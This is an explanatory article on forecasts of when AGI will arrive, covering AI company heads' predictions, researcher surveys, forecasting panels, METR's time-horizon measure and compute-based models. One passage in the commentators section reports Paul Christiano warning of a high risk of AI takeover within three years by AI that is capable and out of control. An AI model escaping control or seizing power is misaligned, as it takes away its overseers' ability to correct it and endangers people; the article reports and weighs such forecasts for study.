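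OpenAI's research goals are easier to check. In autumn 2025 it said it aimed to build an automated "research intern" by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company, by its own measurements, had met the intern goal. The paper defines the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

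The definition doesn't say how often the system has to succeed. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports OpenAI's figures from November. Agents finished 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help, and failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving the software that runs trained models. A human intern with that record would still be useful, but someone would have to check the work. OpenAI has also described the 2028 goal more cautiously, setting a much lower bar than an AI that can do the whole job. The Decoder quotes a post in which Altman and the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expect that AI "may" do "a significant fraction of our research" by then, alongside human researchers.

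### Anthropic

Amodei avoids the term AGI and forecasts "powerful AI", which he also calls "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". His October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* describes it as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, able to work alone for days or weeks, and running as millions of copies. This is far above an ordinary office worker and close to what the AI Futures Project calls TED-AI.

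In that essay Amodei thought powerful AI could come as early as 2026, though it might take much longer. In January 2026, in *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026), he wrote that it could be as little as one to two years away. In June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026), he called powerful AI likely if the scaling laws, the observed link between computing power and ability, continued for "only a year or two longer".

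Critics have accused Amodei of keeping AGI permanently two or three years away. In August 2023 he told Patel that within two or three years a model might pass for a generally well-educated person in an hour's conversation. By 2025 he was giving similar intervals for powerful AI, but that is a different milestone, and chatbots had arguably reached the conversational one by then. His 2024 and 2026 essays are fairer to compare because they concern the same milestone. His earliest date moved from 2026 to 2027 over about fifteen months, so it slipped by less than the time that had passed. He also became more confident, going from "could" in January to "likely" in June.

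### Google DeepMind, xAI, Nvidia and Microsoft

Hassabis has given some of the later dates among company heads. In March 2025 he expected AGI in five to ten years. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026) lists that forecast as pending. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, he gave a 50% chance of AGI by the end of the decade and thought one or two more breakthroughs might be needed. He defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive abilities people have, including scientific creativity, which is a higher standard than most office work requires.

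Musk has pushed back his date for AI smarter than any one human. In March 2024 he predicted it for 2025. At Davos in January 2026 he said it might come by the end of that year and would come no later than 2027. He has also moved his date for AI smarter than all of humanity combined from 2029 to 2030 or 2031.

In March 2024 Huang forecast AGI within five years, guessing that AI would by then do well on any test people could set it. 凤凰网 reports that on Nvidia's earnings call of 26 August 2026 he said AGI had been achieved "for many tasks". Eleven days later he said it had been achieved, without that qualification. On the call he pointed to AVO, Nvidia's software for running agents, which had scored 100% on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games. AVO was running Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which had scored 30.16% without it. Chollet replied within hours that Nvidia had completed only the public demonstration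 games, not the benchmark itself.

Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, told the Financial Times in February 2026 that AI would fully automate most white-collar tasks within 12 to 18 months, or between February and August 2027. In December 2024 he had told The Verge that AGI was plausible within five to seven years. The newer forecast gives a much earlier date, but what it predicts is partly easier than AGI, because an AI could do most of the tasks in an accountant's week and still be unable to do the accountant's job.

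### Commentators

Several commentators shortened their forecasts in autumn 2026. Patel, whose podcast many AI researchers follow, announced on 13 November that he had changed his mind. Earlier that year, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In "The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development", he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason for the change was how fast AI had progressed in mathematics. The same week, Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that some experts thought superintelligent AI could arrive as soon as 2027.

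Christiano, who helped pioneer the training of AI on human feedback, warned at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that month of a "high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to Forbes Australia. He gave no number, so "high" might mean 10% or 60%. Takeover requires AI that is both very capable and out of control, so the chance of very capable AI must be at least as high as the chance of takeover. In October 2023 Christiano had given a 15% chance that by 2030 there would be AI able to build a Dyson sphere, a structure that captures most of a star's energy, and a 40% chance by 2040. The two statements can't be compared exactly, but he is clearly more worried about the near term than he was in 2023.

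Erdil remains the best-known advocate of longer timelines. In a debate on Patel's podcast on 27 November, he gave a median of 2040 for full automation. In April 2025, his median for AI that could do any remote job was 2045. He also gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029.

Marcus has made a testable prediction by betting Miles Brundage that AI will be able to do at most seven of the ten tasks by the end of 2027. Some of the tasks are harder than most people's idea of AGI. Marcus will give $2,000 to charity if he loses, and Brundage will give $20,000 if Marcus wins. At those stakes, the terms favour Marcus unless AI's chance of succeeding is above about 91% (20,000 / 22,000).

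Marcus has a poor record of predicting AI's progress in mathematics. According to Todd, he called Eric Schmidt's July 2025 forecast of rapid progress "pure fantasy". By October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of important open problems, and it proved the Riemann hypothesis the following month.

Opinion has swung in both directions. In October 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, put AGI about a decade away and dismissed the agents of the time as "slop". The podcaster Rob Wiblin recounts that two months later Karpathy was calling them "alien tools" that were "rocking the profession". By the time Wiblin published a video on why experts' timelines had lengthened, they were already shortening again. He found the newer evidence impressive but less decisive than it first looked, because models still struggled with complex real-world tasks.

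The State of AI Report's "AGI 2027" can't be compared with any of these, because it comes without a definition of AGI.

### Three claims whose deadlines have passed

Musk, Amodei and Altman each made a well-known prediction for 2025. AI Forecast Ledger, a website that grades public predictions about AI, marks all three as missed. Its verdict on Musk is the most secure, while the other two depend on how one reads the wording of the predictions.

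Musk posted on X in March 2024 that "AI will probably be smarter than any single human next year", which set a deadline of the end of 2025. "Smarter" is vague, but he must have meant more than knowing more facts than any one person, since language models already did when he wrote the post. On a broader reading the claim failed, because even GPT-5, released in August 2025, could not form lasting memories, which nearly every adult can do. In January 2026 Musk gave a new date for the same milestone, which also implies that it had not yet been reached.

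At the Council on Foreign Relations on 10 March 2025, Amodei said he expected a world "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months, so by 10 September 2025 at the latest. He said AI might be writing essentially all of it within twelve months. If "the code" means all the code that programmers produce, the 90% prediction was wrong, because most companies were far below 90% by September. In October 2025 Amodei defended the prediction as true within Anthropic and a number of companies it worked with. On that narrow reading, he was right or at most a few weeks late.

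The broad reading is more natural, since he had spoken of "the world" rather than his own company. His June 2026 essay makes the weaker, narrower claim that AI writes "most of the code at major AI companies". Neither figure measures how much of a programmer's job AI has taken over. A programmer may type almost none of the code and still do much of the work by deciding what to build, reviewing the result and fixing the design.

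Altman wrote on his blog in January 2025 that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year, a prediction that Fortune (2025) reported along with his confidence that OpenAI knew how to build AGI. He added that they might "materially change the output of companies". Because he wrote only that this "may" happen, the prediction is almost impossible to prove wrong. If we read it as a forecast that it would happen, the first half came true, since programmers were giving real work to coding agents by the end of the year. There is little evidence for the second half outside software. Todd reports that workers used AI for 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025, which was more than most forecasters expected but not much of a change to what companies produce.

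In an August 2026 interview summarized in 虎嗅网's *Sam Altman最新访谈* (2026), Altman admitted that after GPT-4 came out in 2023 he had expected AI to upend the software industry quickly, and that companies and people had changed more slowly than he expected. He gave himself as an example, since he had OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, but still opened emails, copied and pasted text and kept a to-do list as he had for twenty years. He misjudged how quickly people would adopt AI more than what it would be able to do.

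### How far off were they?

AI Forecast Ledger had settled five forecasts by September 2026 and counted one as having come true. Company heads made three of the five, and none of those came true. But Todd reviewed the previous 18 months in October 2026 and found that AI company leaders had been only a little too optimistic, while most other groups had been too pessimistic. He estimated that things the leaders expected in six months took between six and 18 months.

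These findings are compatible because they are based on different measures. The Ledger records whether an event happened by its deadline, so an event that comes a month late counts the same as one that comes twenty years late. Todd measures how late it was. The Ledger is also meant to grade the "loudest" predictions, which are likely to be bolder than average. Three claims are also too few to establish a success rate.

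Todd's rule amounts to multiplying the predicted wait by one to three. If it held, Amodei's June 2026 forecast of one to two years would become one to six, and powerful AI would arrive between mid-2027 and mid-2032. Musk's original 21 months would stretch to as much as 63, ending in mid-2029. So even fully correcting for the optimism Todd found gives fairly early dates.

But the rule may not apply to AGI forecasts. It describes a period of unusually fast progress, and it fits short-range claims about skills like coding better than claims about AI that surpasses people at everything. An unsolved problem, such as lasting memory, could make AGI take much more than three times as long as forecast, even if it hasn't delayed improvements in coding.

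Companies have also been too cautious. In November 2025, OpenAI predicted in *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) that AI would make "very small discoveries" in 2026 and more significant ones in 2028 and beyond. AI produced significant results in mathematics during 2026, so OpenAI's forecast was about two years too slow, even though the company had every incentive to overstate progress.

### Do short dates serve the people who give them?

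Company heads have large financial stakes in AGI. Brockman testified that his stake in OpenAI was worth nearly $30 billion, although he had invested none of his own money, and Newsday (2026) gives the company's value as $852 billion. In November 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had committed roughly $1.4 trillion to computing infrastructure while its revenue was about $13 billion a year. The commitments equaled more than a century of revenue at that rate. Investors would hardly accept such a plan unless they expected AI to become far more valuable. 凤凰网 argues that Altman also needs to claim AGI before OpenAI's planned stock market listing in 2027, because a rival will already have listed at a higher value.

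These incentives are a good reason not to take a chief executive's word for a date, but they don't show that the date is wrong. They also can't explain why company heads disagree. Hassabis has commercial reasons to promise AGI soon, as Altman does, but he gives a later date. Erdil co-founded Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate work. He would presumably benefit if investors thought full automation was close, but his median estimate is 2040.

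Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs an AI research programme at Cambridge, suggested another explanation for the gap between academics and company heads in Fortune (2025). People who are very optimistic about present techniques are more likely to join companies that invest heavily in them. If so, company heads may sincerely believe their forecasts, but their agreement would still be weak evidence that they are right, because people who expected AGI to take fifty years would mostly have chosen other careers.

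Their behaviour offers some evidence of sincerity. In September 2026, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer and that companies should slow down. He published a second essay on 30 November. According to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve security and alignment. Also on 30 November, Altman called for limits on superintelligence, according to *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026).

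A sceptic can answer that warnings are easy to make and make the product sound powerful. Altman's call for limits required no sacrifice from OpenAI when he made it. Anthropic's delay is better evidence that a company believes its warnings, since falling six weeks behind in a close race may lose it customers. Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on improving later ones. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) considers that absurdly short for a danger of the size Amodei describes. Häggström's complaint is that Anthropic is doing too little if it believes its own forecast, but one would also expect this behaviour from a company that only partly believed its forecast.

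A slowdown would make the forecasts less accurate. Amodei's June forecast depends on the scaling laws continuing to hold and, in practice, on companies scaling at the same speed. If Anthropic and its rivals slowed down, as he now recommends, powerful AI would come later than he predicted even if he was right about the technology.

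## What do surveys of researchers and panels of forecasters expect?

Surveyed researchers and forecasters mostly expect AGI later than company heads do, with dates ranging from the early 2030s to the middle of the century or beyond. They are a much larger group, and most of them have less money at stake. But the dates depend heavily on who answers and how the question is worded, and most respondents have underestimated AI progress since 2024.

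| Respondents | When | Milestone | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers (AI Impacts) | June–August 2022 | Machines better and cheaper than people at every task | 2060 |
| AI researchers (AI Impacts) | October 2023 | Machines better and cheaper than people at every task | 2047 |
| AI researchers (AI Impacts) | October 2023 | Machines better and cheaper than people in every occupation | 2116 |
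| Metaculus forecasters | February 2026 | A four-part test that includes robotics | 2033 |
| LEAP's experts | April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 2050, if before 2100 |
| LEAP's superforecasters | April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 2047, if before 2100 |

### Every task or every occupation?

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to its *FAQ*. The dates respondents gave in 2022 and 2023 are outdated because they predate reasoning models, but those two rounds still show how much a question's wording affects the answers. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report surveying people who had published in leading AI venues the year before. They received 738 responses in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023, and randomly assigned respondents different versions of many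 questions.

In 2023, 1,714 researchers gave dates for high-level machine intelligence, which requires machines to beat human workers at every task. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this by 2047. A group of 774 gave dates for full automation of labor, which requires machines to beat human workers in every occupation, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2116. These dates are 69 years apart, even though the two milestones should arrive at about the same time. The gap was also more than sixty years in 2016 and 2022.

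Grace and colleagues don't know the cause, but they point out other differences between the questions. They told only the people asked about tasks to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The people asked about occupations first had to give dates for automating the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. People who have just thought of such a job may well give a later date for all jobs.

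Some respondents may also have misread the question. They were supposed to consider feasibility and ignore adoption, but even a review of the field, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), describes full automation as requiring economic deployment. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, published by 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit that Todd co-founded, suggests that respondents may have imagined people still working as priests, for example, or may not have thought carefully.

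The forecasts also depended on the form of the answer. Half the respondents estimated how many years it would take for the chance of a milestone to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half estimated the chance that it would arrive within set periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. For high-level machine intelligence, the first group gave a 50% chance within 17 years, by about 2040, while the second gave a 50% chance within 34 years, by about 2057. The published date of 2047 combines both groups.

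Getting from these answers to a single date involves further choices, which Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, examines. Each respondent supplies only three points, such as a 10% chance in five years, 50% in 20 years and 90% in 60. AI Impacts fits a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each person's points and averages the curves:

F(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] / n

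Here Fᵢ(t) is the chance respondent i gives of the milestone arriving by year t. The published median is the year in which the average of these chances, F(t), reaches 50%, which may differ from the median of the respondents' own dates. Averaging also hides disagreement. The combined forecast gave high-level machine intelligence a 10% chance by 2027, which would be the result if everyone gave it 10%, or if a tenth of respondents were certain and the rest ruled it out. The actual answers varied widely.

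OpenAI launched ChatGPT between the two rounds, and the date by which respondents expected AI to be able to do every task moved 13 years earlier, from 2060 to 2047. That date had moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022. The dates for 32 specific tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a good history essay, moved earlier by one year on average. Respondents already expected most of these tasks fairly soon, so the dates had less room to move. Even so, ChatGPT seems to have changed researchers' general outlook more than their estimates for particular skills.

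Respondents also gave estimates for something close to superintelligence, namely AI vastly better than humans at all professions. Their median estimates were a 10% chance that it would arrive within two years of high-level machine intelligence and a 60% chance within 30 years. Combined with a date of 2047 for high-level machine intelligence, this would put superintelligence in the second half of the century. The median respondent also saw about an even chance that AI doing nearly all research would make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. The two answers are compatible, because someone might think superintelligence almost certain within 30 years if that acceleration happens and unlikely if it doesn't, which averages out at around 60%.

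The fourth round, in December 2024, surveyed over 1,000 researchers who had published at top conferences, and AI Impacts released the results in 2026. Todd reports that the median respondent did not expect AI to solve an unsolved mathematics problem comparable to a Millennium Prize Problem until about 2054. The Millennium Prize Problems are seven famous questions, each with a million-dollar prize.

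### Can scaling alone produce AGI?

Sceptics of current architectures often cite a survey that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published in March 2025. Of its 475 respondents, 76% considered it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that scaling up current AI approaches would yield AGI, as Voss (2026) reports in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034*. The question was about the route to AGI and set no date, so the result cannot be used as a forecast of when AGI will arrive.

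Someone can agree with the 76% and still expect AGI soon. Hassabis gives a 50% chance of AGI by 2030 but thinks one or two more breakthroughs may be needed, so he could reasonably call scaling alone unlikely to succeed. Conversely, someone might expect scaling to work eventually but think the necessary chips and power stations will take thirty years to build. "Unlikely" is also vague, since one respondent might use it for a 5% chance and another for 35%.

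It is also unclear what respondents took "current approaches" to mean. Reasoning models had been on the market for only about six months in March 2025, so some respondents may have taken the phrase to mean larger networks trained on more text. That is a narrower method than the one companies use now, which relies heavily on reinforcement learning and test-time compute. Others may have been making the much stronger claim that neural networks in general would fall short. The 76% is good evidence that most of these researchers doubted scaling would be enough, but weak evidence of what they thought was missing.

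Where researchers work may affect their answers. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers at AI companies and universities in August and September 2025. The academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the company researchers. Yet 20 of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, even though participants disagreed about when it might happen. The sample is too small to measure the divide, but the interviews give a reason to expect later dates from a survey of mostly academics than from one of company staff.

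### LEAP's forecast for AGI

LEAP surveys the same people repeatedly, so it can track who changes their mind and who turns out to be right. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the panel and recruited over 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. Participants appear to take the work seriously, as *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys.

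"Expert" has a broad meaning here. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) lists 277 expert respondents: 63 computer scientists, 57 people working in industry, 60 economists and 97 research staff at policy think tanks. An economist may know better than a computer scientist how quickly companies adopt technology, but is less likely to know whether a new training method will work.

The panel gave its dates for AGI in its eighth wave, between 20 April and 11 May 2026. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert gave an 80% probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI existed. Assuming this would happen, the experts gave a median date of 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

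Headlines that give the experts' date as 2050 leave out the 20% chance that the panel won't agree before 2100. Including it gives the following rough probabilities:

- by 2039: 0.80 × 0.25 = 20%
- by 2050: 0.80 × 0.50 = 40%
- by 2065: 0.80 × 0.75 = 60%

The probability of AGI therefore reaches 50% between 2050 and 2065, at around 2057 if it rises steadily between those years. The calculation is approximate because it multiplies medians from two separate questions. It still gives a one-in-five chance of AGI by 2039, which is high for an event most of these experts think is decades away.

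The need for agreement may also make the dates later. People disagreed about whether Astra was AGI, and a panel might take years to form a majority after the technology has met the definition. But a majority could also form too early if panelists applied the definition loosely.

Such forecasts are easy to misread, as an earlier LEAP question shows. Panelists had to predict what share of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that AI progress had been slow, moderate or rapid. The average expert's figure for "rapid" was 23%, which the Forecasting Research Institute at first presented as a 23% chance of rapid progress. But a forecaster who is sure that 23% of panelists will choose "rapid" gives the same answer as one who sees a 23% chance that all of them will and a 77% chance that none will. The institute corrected its wording after criticism, according to a comment on its *Introducing LEAP*.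 The AGI question avoids this problem because panelists estimate the probability of a majority.

LEAP's experts expect AI to have a large impact by 2040, whether or not it becomes AGI. They rated its likely impact on statistician Nate Silver's scale, which puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. On average, they gave a 35% chance that AI's impact will be at level 8 and a 35% chance that it will be at level 9 or 10. They therefore think AI is more likely to be at least as important as agriculture by 2040 than to be accepted as AGI by most of the panel by then.

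Panelists have also raised their expectations. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered in both mid-2025 and spring 2026, the experts' average rating rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The public's average barely changed. The spring dates for AGI predate that autumn's results in mathematics. LEAP's next two waves turned to AI's risks and benefits instead, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* and *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* describe.

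### Metaculus and other groups of forecasters

Forecasters on Metaculus expect AGI much earlier. In February 2026, based on nearly 2,000 forecasts, they put the chance of AGI at 25% by 2029 and 50% by 2033, according to 80,000 Hours. In 2020, the median forecast had been about 50 years away. It then fell sharply, but by February 2026 the 25% and 50% dates were both two years later than they had been a year before, so forecasters thought AGI was further away than they had then.

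The robot-assembly condition makes the Metaculus definition too strict, but 80,000 Hours also considers it too loose, because a system could meet it without being able to work alone for long periods or have new scientific ideas. A breakthrough in robot hands could therefore resolve the Metaculus question while AI still couldn't do most office jobs.

Other forecasters using the same definition have given quite different timelines. In a 2022 survey, 33 superforecasters gave a median 25% chance of AGI by 2048. In 2023, Samotsvety, a group of successful forecasters with a strong interest in AI, gave about a 28% chance by 2030. The release of ChatGPT between the two forecasts may explain part of the difference. The superforecasters also knew less about AI, and events have already disproved some of their predictions about the growth of training compute. Samotsvety and Metaculus attract people who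 already think AI is important.

Crowds of forecasters have a good general record. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes a study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* of about one million resolved questions and contracts on four platforms. The forecasts, which covered periods from hours to years, generally matched how often events happened, but they were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. Forecasting AGI in 2050 is different because no one has a record of forecasting unprecedented technology 25 years ahead.

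### How the forecasts have fared

Shorter-range forecasts are easier to check. In his October 2026 review, Todd found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI the most. Experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred.

| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of very difficult maths problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030 | 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026 |
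| LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
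| Solution to a maths problem of Millennium Prize rank | AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd's own forecasts for the two tests were higher than most, so the typical panelist missed by more. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports a survey from November and December 2025 in which the experts' median forecast for the top score on LiveCodeBench Pro's hard problems was 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% shortly after the survey closed.

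The experts were wrong by years, but the score exaggerates how suddenly AI improved. A reader of the institute's report pointed out that the set contained only 15 problems, so each was worth almost seven percentage points. Before GPT-5.2, the four best models had solved one problem each, and together they had solved three different problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, only two more than those models had solved together.

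Forecasts for METR's time horizon were closer. When LEAP's eighth wave opened in April 2026, the best AI had an 80% success rate on software tasks that take a skilled person 1.5 hours. The median expert expected the time horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. Before the survey closed, METR put Anthropic's Mythos Preview at 3 hours and 6 minutes, so most of the growth that panelists expected over eight months had happened in three weeks. The median forecast for when AI would reach eight hours was 2030 among experts, 2028 among superforecasters and 2037 among the public.

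The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize Problem about the equations of fluid flow, according to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026). The forecast from researchers surveyed in December 2024 was off by about 28 years. Todd had given only a 7% chance of AI solving a Millennium Prize Problem by the end of 2027.

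LEAP's experts did somewhat better. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports that in August and September 2025 they gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. At a constant yearly chance, that is about 6% a year, so the solution surprised them too. Their question was easier because it counted substantial help. They had also seen AI reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad that July, which the researchers had not seen in December 2024.

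In 2020, the AI researcher Christian Szegedy predicted that computers would overtake people at proving theorems by 2030, because they had overtaken people at chess in the 1990s and at Go in the 2010s. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) says that mathematicians took this for a joke because it rested on two data points, but that his estimate now looks conservative. Two data points are still a weak basis for a forecast, but the episode shows that experts can dismiss a correct forecast because the argument for it is weak.

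Revenue forecasts were mostly too low, though by a smaller margin. *AI 2027* predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, but Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. Todd still considers the scenario one of the most accurate forecasts, because events overall had moved 70–90% as fast as it described. Todd's own median forecast, $225 billion in revenue for leading AI companies by the end of 2026, may have been too high.

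Most forecasters expected AI to cause no large change in GDP or employment by late 2026, and none has appeared. This is compatible with the rapid growth in AI revenue, since $100 billion a year is only about 0.1% of the world economy. The forecast was also easier to get right, because large economies seldom change much in 18 months and someone who knew nothing about AI could have predicted the same.

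### Do the misses mean that AGI will come sooner?

AI reached 94% on FrontierMath in 2026, and anyone who expected that in about 2030 has some reason to bring other dates forward. Most of the errors since 2022 have also underestimated progress. 80,000 Hours notes that researchers in 2022 did not expect AI to be able to write simple Python programs until around 2027, but it could do so by 2024 at the latest. The Forecasting Research Institute found earlier that experts and superforecasters had underestimated progress on the MATH, MMLU and QuaLITY tests.

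However, researchers have sometimes grown less optimistic. Grace and colleagues asked about the same 18 tasks in 2016, 2022 and 2023, and researchers gave later dates for 15 of them in the later rounds. Judged by the later answers, the 2016 researchers were too optimistic about most of the tasks. Researchers are therefore not consistently too pessimistic, and subtracting a few years from their forecasts would not reliably correct them.

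Todd attributes his own missed forecasts to two mistakes. He gave too much weight to the possibility that AI progress, which had sped up in 2024, would return to its older, slower trend. He also expected test scores to rise by a fixed number of points rather than by a fixed proportion. A rise from 2% to 4% is a doubling, so the equivalent rise from 10% is to 20%, not 12%. His forecasts improved once he corrected both mistakes at the end of 2025. He could make both corrections without taking a view on whether AI can learn on the job or do every kind of office work.

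Progress on tests can say little about the date of AGI because AGI requires many abilities at once. If each necessary ability i arrives in year Tᵢ, AGI arrives only with the last of them:

T(AGI) = max(T₁, T₂, …, Tₖ)

Suppose a forecaster expected AI to do original mathematics in 2045 and to learn reliably on the job in 2050, and therefore expected AGI in 2050. If AI does original mathematics in 2026, the forecaster was wrong about that by 19 years but would still expect AGI in 2050, because AI still can't learn reliably on the job. The AGI forecast would change only if progress in mathematics made that problem easier to solve, perhaps by helping AI to do AI research, or if it showed that the forecaster had been too pessimistic about AI in general.

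The misses are also less independent than they appear. FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro and METR's tasks all involve mathematics or software, where a program can often check the answer and reinforcement learning works especially well. A forecaster who underestimated reinforcement learning would have been wrong on all three. Forecasts of revenue and of AI's use at work were broader tests, and they missed by smaller margins.

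The solution to Navier–Stokes matters most to people who put AGI decades away because they thought AI couldn't have original ideas. They have lost one of their main reasons for expecting it late. Todd was partly in this position, having expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights. The result matters much less to Tadepalli, who doubts that developers can collect enough data for AI to master every field.

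LEAP's experts already knew about many of the misses when they chose 2050. They may have been slow to change their minds, or had reasons that test scores don't address. It would help to know what dates the most accurate panelists give for AGI. Even on LiveCodeBench Pro, a quarter of the superforecasters expected a score of at least 60% by 2030, far above the experts' median of 33%. The Forecasting Research Institute plans to find out which panelists were most accurate on such questions and what they believe about other questions.

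## How do forecasting models turn measured trends into a date?

Forecasters estimate how fast some measure of AI is growing and what level a milestone requires, then calculate when the measure will reach that level. The older models based the required level on the human brain. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" estimated the computation needed to train a network comparable to the brain, allowed for better algorithms, and reached a median of 2050 for AI with at least the impact of the Industrial Revolution. Tom Davidson's 2023 compute-centred model added feedback, since AI that automates some research tasks speeds up progress on the rest. It gave 2040 for AGI. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), computing power and algorithms have both improved faster than Davidson expected, and his model with updated figures gives a median in the late 2020s or early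 2030s.

### How METR measures a time horizon

Newer forecasting models take the required level from tests of AI instead of from the brain. Most rely on the time horizon, which expresses AI ability in units of human working time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced this measure.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to complete self-contained tasks as quickly as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, or an expert's estimate where METR has no reliable timings. An AI agent then makes six attempts at each task. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which amounts to

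p(t) = 1 / [1 + (t/h)^β]

where p(t) is the chance that the agent succeeds at a task of length t, and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is exactly one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the length at which the curve passes through 0.8. If h is 12 hours and β is 2/3, the agent's 80% horizon is an eighth as long, or 90 minutes.

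A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours; agents usually finish them several times faster. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and results vary widely even among tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR timed were new to each task, so an employee who already knew the code would probably have needed less time.

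In January 2026, the longest 50% horizon was about five hours. Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, and in March she conceded in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecast already looked much too low (Cotra, 2026). By 20 November, when METR published new measurements, the best models, including GPT-6 Astra, could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026).

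The doubling time has shortened too. METR (2026) calculated in January that the 50% horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019, but every 131 days since 2023. Faisal gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months (110 days) for the November update.

### From a trend to an Automated Coder

The simplest forecast extends the line on METR's graph until it reaches a horizon long enough for an Automated Coder (AC). The AI Futures Project starts from the same line but thinks this method leaves out too much. Growth in computing power may slow as companies run short of chips, electricity or money. AI may speed up AI research. The time horizon may grow faster than exponentially, because an AI that could outperform people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, which no exponential curve reaches.

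The group's model therefore tracks effective compute as well as the calendar:

effective compute = training compute × software efficiency

If a company triples its training compute and its researchers halve the compute needed for a given result, effective compute rises sixfold. The calculation then runs in a loop:

1. The forecaster decides what time horizon an AC would need. The trend in horizons gives the effective compute at which AI would reach it.
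2. As effective compute grows, AI can do a larger share of coding tasks. The share follows an S-shaped curve, slow at first, then fast, then slow again.
3. The extra coding labour lets the company run its research faster. The gain is limited because experiments also need computing power and because good ideas get harder to find.
4. Research raises software efficiency, which raises effective compute, and the loop starts again.

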